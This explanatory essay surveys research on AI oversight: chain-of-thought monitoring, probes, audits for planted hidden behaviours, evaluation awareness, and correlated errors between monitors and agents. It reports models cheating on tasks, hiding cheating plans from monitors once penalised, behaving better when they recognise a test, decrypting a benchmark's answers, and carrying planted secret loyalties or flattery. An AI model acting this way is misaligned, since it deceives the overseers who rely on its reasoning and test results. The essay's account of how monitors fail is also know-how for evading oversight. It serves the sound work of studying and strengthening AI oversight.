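Earlier experiments found that monitors caught nearly everything when a model needed its reasoning to do the task. Bürger and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how much reasoning the monitored behaviour takes. If so, a monitor should be good at catching an agent that plans a break-in over many steps, but poor at noticing one that slightly favours a particular supplier in every recommendation. The study used harmless medical questions and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the 19 per cent figure doesn't estimate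 how often leading models hide misconduct. The method also can't show whether any single answer depended on the missing fact.

Models may also learn to control what appears in their reasoning. OpenAI found that its reasoning models struggled to do this, even when told they were being monitored. Larger models had more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. More recently, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

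### Why rewarding innocent reasoning spoils it

A developer whose monitor finds plans to cheat will be tempted to penalise them in training. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a coding test. Honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time, and cheating always passes. The developer deducts 1 point whenever the monitor sees a plan to cheat. The average scores are then:

- honest work, 0.3
- cheating with a written plan, 0
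- cheating without a written plan, 1

The penalty stops the model from writing down plans to cheat, but, as with penalised confessions, training favours cheating that the monitor can't see. Honest work would earn more if the model could rarely cheat without writing out the plan, for example if unwritten cheating passed only 20 per cent of the time. But a developer can't count on this, because repeated training gives the model a lot of practice at cheating without a written plan.

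Managers can respond to a board's measurements in the same way. If directors judge a factory by the share of recorded door-plug openings that inspectors checked, a manager can most easily improve the figure by recording fewer openings.

A developer has one advantage over a board, which is that it can read a model's reasoning without letting what it reads affect the model's rewards. Directors can't keep what they read separate from managers' incentives for long, because managers will notice if directors act on a figure.

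A developer can accidentally train against a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, even when it wants to avoid doing so. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that such accidents give overseers a misleading picture of current models. Overseers may see bad behaviour and think it was unintentional because the reasoning looked innocent. Later models that learn from the affected reasoning could inherit the problem. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring, so protecting that monitoring had not been a top priority for the company.

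Keeping graders away from the reasoning may also not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that rewards that don't capture what the developer wants can make the reasoning less useful to monitors. It also warns that training on the answer can change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. Future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, leaving a monitor with little to read.

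Developers could instead reward reasoning for being informative. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a training method that bases the reward on a fixed monitor and a separate check of the outcome. A model that frankly describes its cheating does not necessarily score badly, so training puts less pressure on it to hide what it did. But the model may learn to write whatever convinces that monitor, so the researchers tested the result with three monitors not used in training.

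### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can collect the activations for statements they know to be true or false and fit a simple formula, called a *probe*, that separates the two groups. They can then use the probe to score new activations without asking the model any questions about itself.

However, a probe depends on the examples used to build it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes built without labelled examples picked up features unrelated to truth. Other probes worked on one kind of task but not another. A probe that separates true from false statements about geography may not recognise a false statement about a deleted file.

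Interpretability can reveal things a model doesn't put into words. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used it to check whether the model suspected that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the findings, breaks down the turns in those conversations:

| Evidence that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal evidence | 9.4% |
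| Clear internal evidence only | 6.5% |
| In words only | 0.8% |
| Both in words and internally | 0.3% |

In 6.8 per cent of turns, there was clear internal evidence that the model was thinking about a test. It wrote nothing about this in about 96 per cent of those turns, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed them. The model mentioned a test in 1.1 per cent of turns, but the internal evidence was clear in only about a quarter of these. An overseer therefore needs to check both the text and the internal evidence, since interpretability also missed most of the cases that were visible in the text.

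### Auditing for a planted behaviour

An auditor can use all these methods together. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often such an audit would find a hidden problem by planting problems in AI models. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or a habit of flattering users. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the copies not to confess in two ways, making 56 models in total.

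The auditor was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target as a human auditor would, and in most experiments it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and tool:

| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an earlier round of automated tests | 30.9% |
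| Adjusting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second model that writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| A second model that writes passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Tools for examining the target model's internals helped the auditor less than the best tools for varying what the target was asked to write. On one group of models, five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but they were much less useful on other models. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the auditor used them too little, could not tell useful results from noise, or did not work out what the results meant. Directors can likewise struggle to find and interpret the useful information in a thick pack of board papers.

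Kinds of audit that often missed one behaviour were better at finding another. Using only ordinary chat, the auditor found a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With the transcripts of earlier tests, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 and the deference in 41. An overseer would do better to commission two different kinds of audit than to repeat the more successful one.

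These success rates are hard to apply to a hidden objective that arose by accident, because they depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found it more than 80 per cent of the time when they had trained on invented documents describing it, but was much less helpful when they had used example conversations instead. Nobody knows which case an accidental objective would resemble.

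Another limitation is that the auditor makes ten guesses. Even a successful audit may leave the overseer with nine wrong ones to check, and an auditor who must make ten guesses will also make ten about a harmless model.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model may recognise a seeded test, just as an inspector may recognise planted debris. An AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the overseer learns little about how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that a safety claim can be no sounder than the test that supports it.

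For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

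Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models' ability to recognize tests rose from almost nothing to nearly the American level within a few months. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes of models' internal activations separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes in its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, using interpretability tools and a model as judge. The judge model flagged 43 per cent of transcripts as ones where this awareness had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected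 that the company had given little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the test results make the model look better or worse than it is.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can now be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests of two Claude models on a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Some runs included a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent without it and 7 per cent with it.

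A developer that tested Fable 5.2 only with the line would expect about 70 cases of cheating in 1,000 similar tasks but might get 340. Even 340 could be too low, since the model may have suspected a test without being told. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task, and its author calls it tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, so its good results on honesty tests may not extend to its other work.

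In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it correctly what the test measured substantially improved its results, while telling it something false made them substantially worse.

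I think this helps explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line announced a test and also stated that the benchmark measured behaviour. An inspector who knows only that a test is under way may search harder for everything, but will look for rags if he knows the test concerns them. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may even behave badly in a test and well in ordinary use.

The evidence is mixed on how much it matters that models can recognise tests. When it released Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model could largely tell tests from real use but that this had changed its behaviour only modestly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. It also cites an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment because the model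 seemed to recognise the test. That was sensible, because a good result could have meant either that the model was safe or that it could detect what the evaluator wanted.

Tests of ability can fail in a similar way. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model identified the web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

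A board would keep the date of a surprise inspection from the factory manager. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, similarly proposes removing details of particular tests and oversight methods from the text that AI models learn from. Cam admits the case rests heavily on intuition. Removing these details would make a familiar test harder to recognise, but a capable model could still notice that a supposed customer's request is oddly convenient for an examiner.

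### Rerunning and copying an agent

Someone overseeing an AI agent can run it through almost the same situation a thousand times, changing one fact each time, which a board can't do with its chief executive. Bürger and colleagues removed one sentence and ran the model again, and found influences that were missing from the model's reasoning. The experiment with Fable 5.2 added a sentence instead of removing one.

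Reruns also help detect rare misconduct. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts at a task, a single test will almost certainly miss it. In 3,000 independent attempts, the overseer has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. But all the attempts are at the same task, so if the agent recognises it as a test, the results may show only how the agent behaves when tested.

Basing tests on real work should help. OpenAI researchers have taken real conversations, removed the last reply, and had the model being tested write a new one. The request is then genuine, but the earlier replies may still come from a different model. Li and colleagues found that those replies could affect how much a conversation seemed like a test, even after researchers had replaced its last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the one being tested where possible.

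An agent's actions are harder to rerun than its words. An overseer can't send a customer the same email a thousand times or repeatedly delete a live database, so it has to simulate the customer and copy the database. Any flaw in the simulation could let the agent recognise that it is in one.

An overseer with access to a model's internals can sometimes weaken its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had created it, but an overseer of an ordinary model would not know whether the adjustment had removed the recognition or changed something else.

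These advantages belong mainly to the developer. An outside researcher can usually send a closed model as many questions as the budget allows, but can't read its activations or retrain a copy. Even reruns can be expensive. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though they studied only small models. A regulator doing this kind of work needs a legal right to access the model's internals and enough computing power to study them.

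### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

People can't read every log and chain of thought, so developers use models to monitor other models. A monitor is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the agent, because it won't flag them. Two models can fail together simply because they learned the same thing from similar data, whereas two reporting channels in a company may fail together because one manager blocks both.

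Gorbett and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which two models separately judge whether a claim is true. Suppose they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. Both accept the same false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part is the overlap we would expect by chance, and the second is the extra overlap because the models tend to err together. In one set of tests, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies these figures to invented error rates:

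| Pair of models | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Each accepts 10%, unrelated errors | 0 | 1.0% |
| Each accepts 10%, same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Each accepts 10%, different families | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| One accepts 10% and the other 5%, same family | 0.36 | 2.9% |

Shared errors make the pair about four times worse than if its members failed independently. Choosing a monitor from another family helps a little, but choosing a more accurate one from the same family helps more in this example. Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families made no consistent difference. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

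Adding more monitors also helps less than their number suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two votes. Developers can't assume that better models will solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities grew. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. A more accurate monitor still makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes the agent also makes.

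An overseer can detect some of the errors two models share, even without knowing the right answers. For example, it can ask both models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is smaller than 72. If both answer yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. The overseer could ask models that monitor agents similar pairs of questions, such as whether the user had authorised a deletion and whether the user had not. But the check misses the error if both models consistently give the same wrong answer. In some of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it exposed fewer than a tenth of the shared errors.

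There is also a good argument for making the monitor as close to the agent as possible. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer trained to answer questions about an agent's behaviour. The observer shares the agent's weights (the numbers set during training), so it can use the whole computation that produced the behaviour. It did better than existing oversight methods, and substantially better than outside models trained on the same data.

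The two findings are compatible because the monitors have different jobs. An observer that shares the agent's weights is well placed to report what the agent did and what it was responding to, but it is a poor judge of whether the agent's beliefs are correct. Suppose an agent takes a customer's vague message as permission to delete old records. The observer may report this accurately but not flag it as a problem, because it interprets the message the same way. A monitor from another company may well interpret it that way too, so someone has to ask the customer what they meant.
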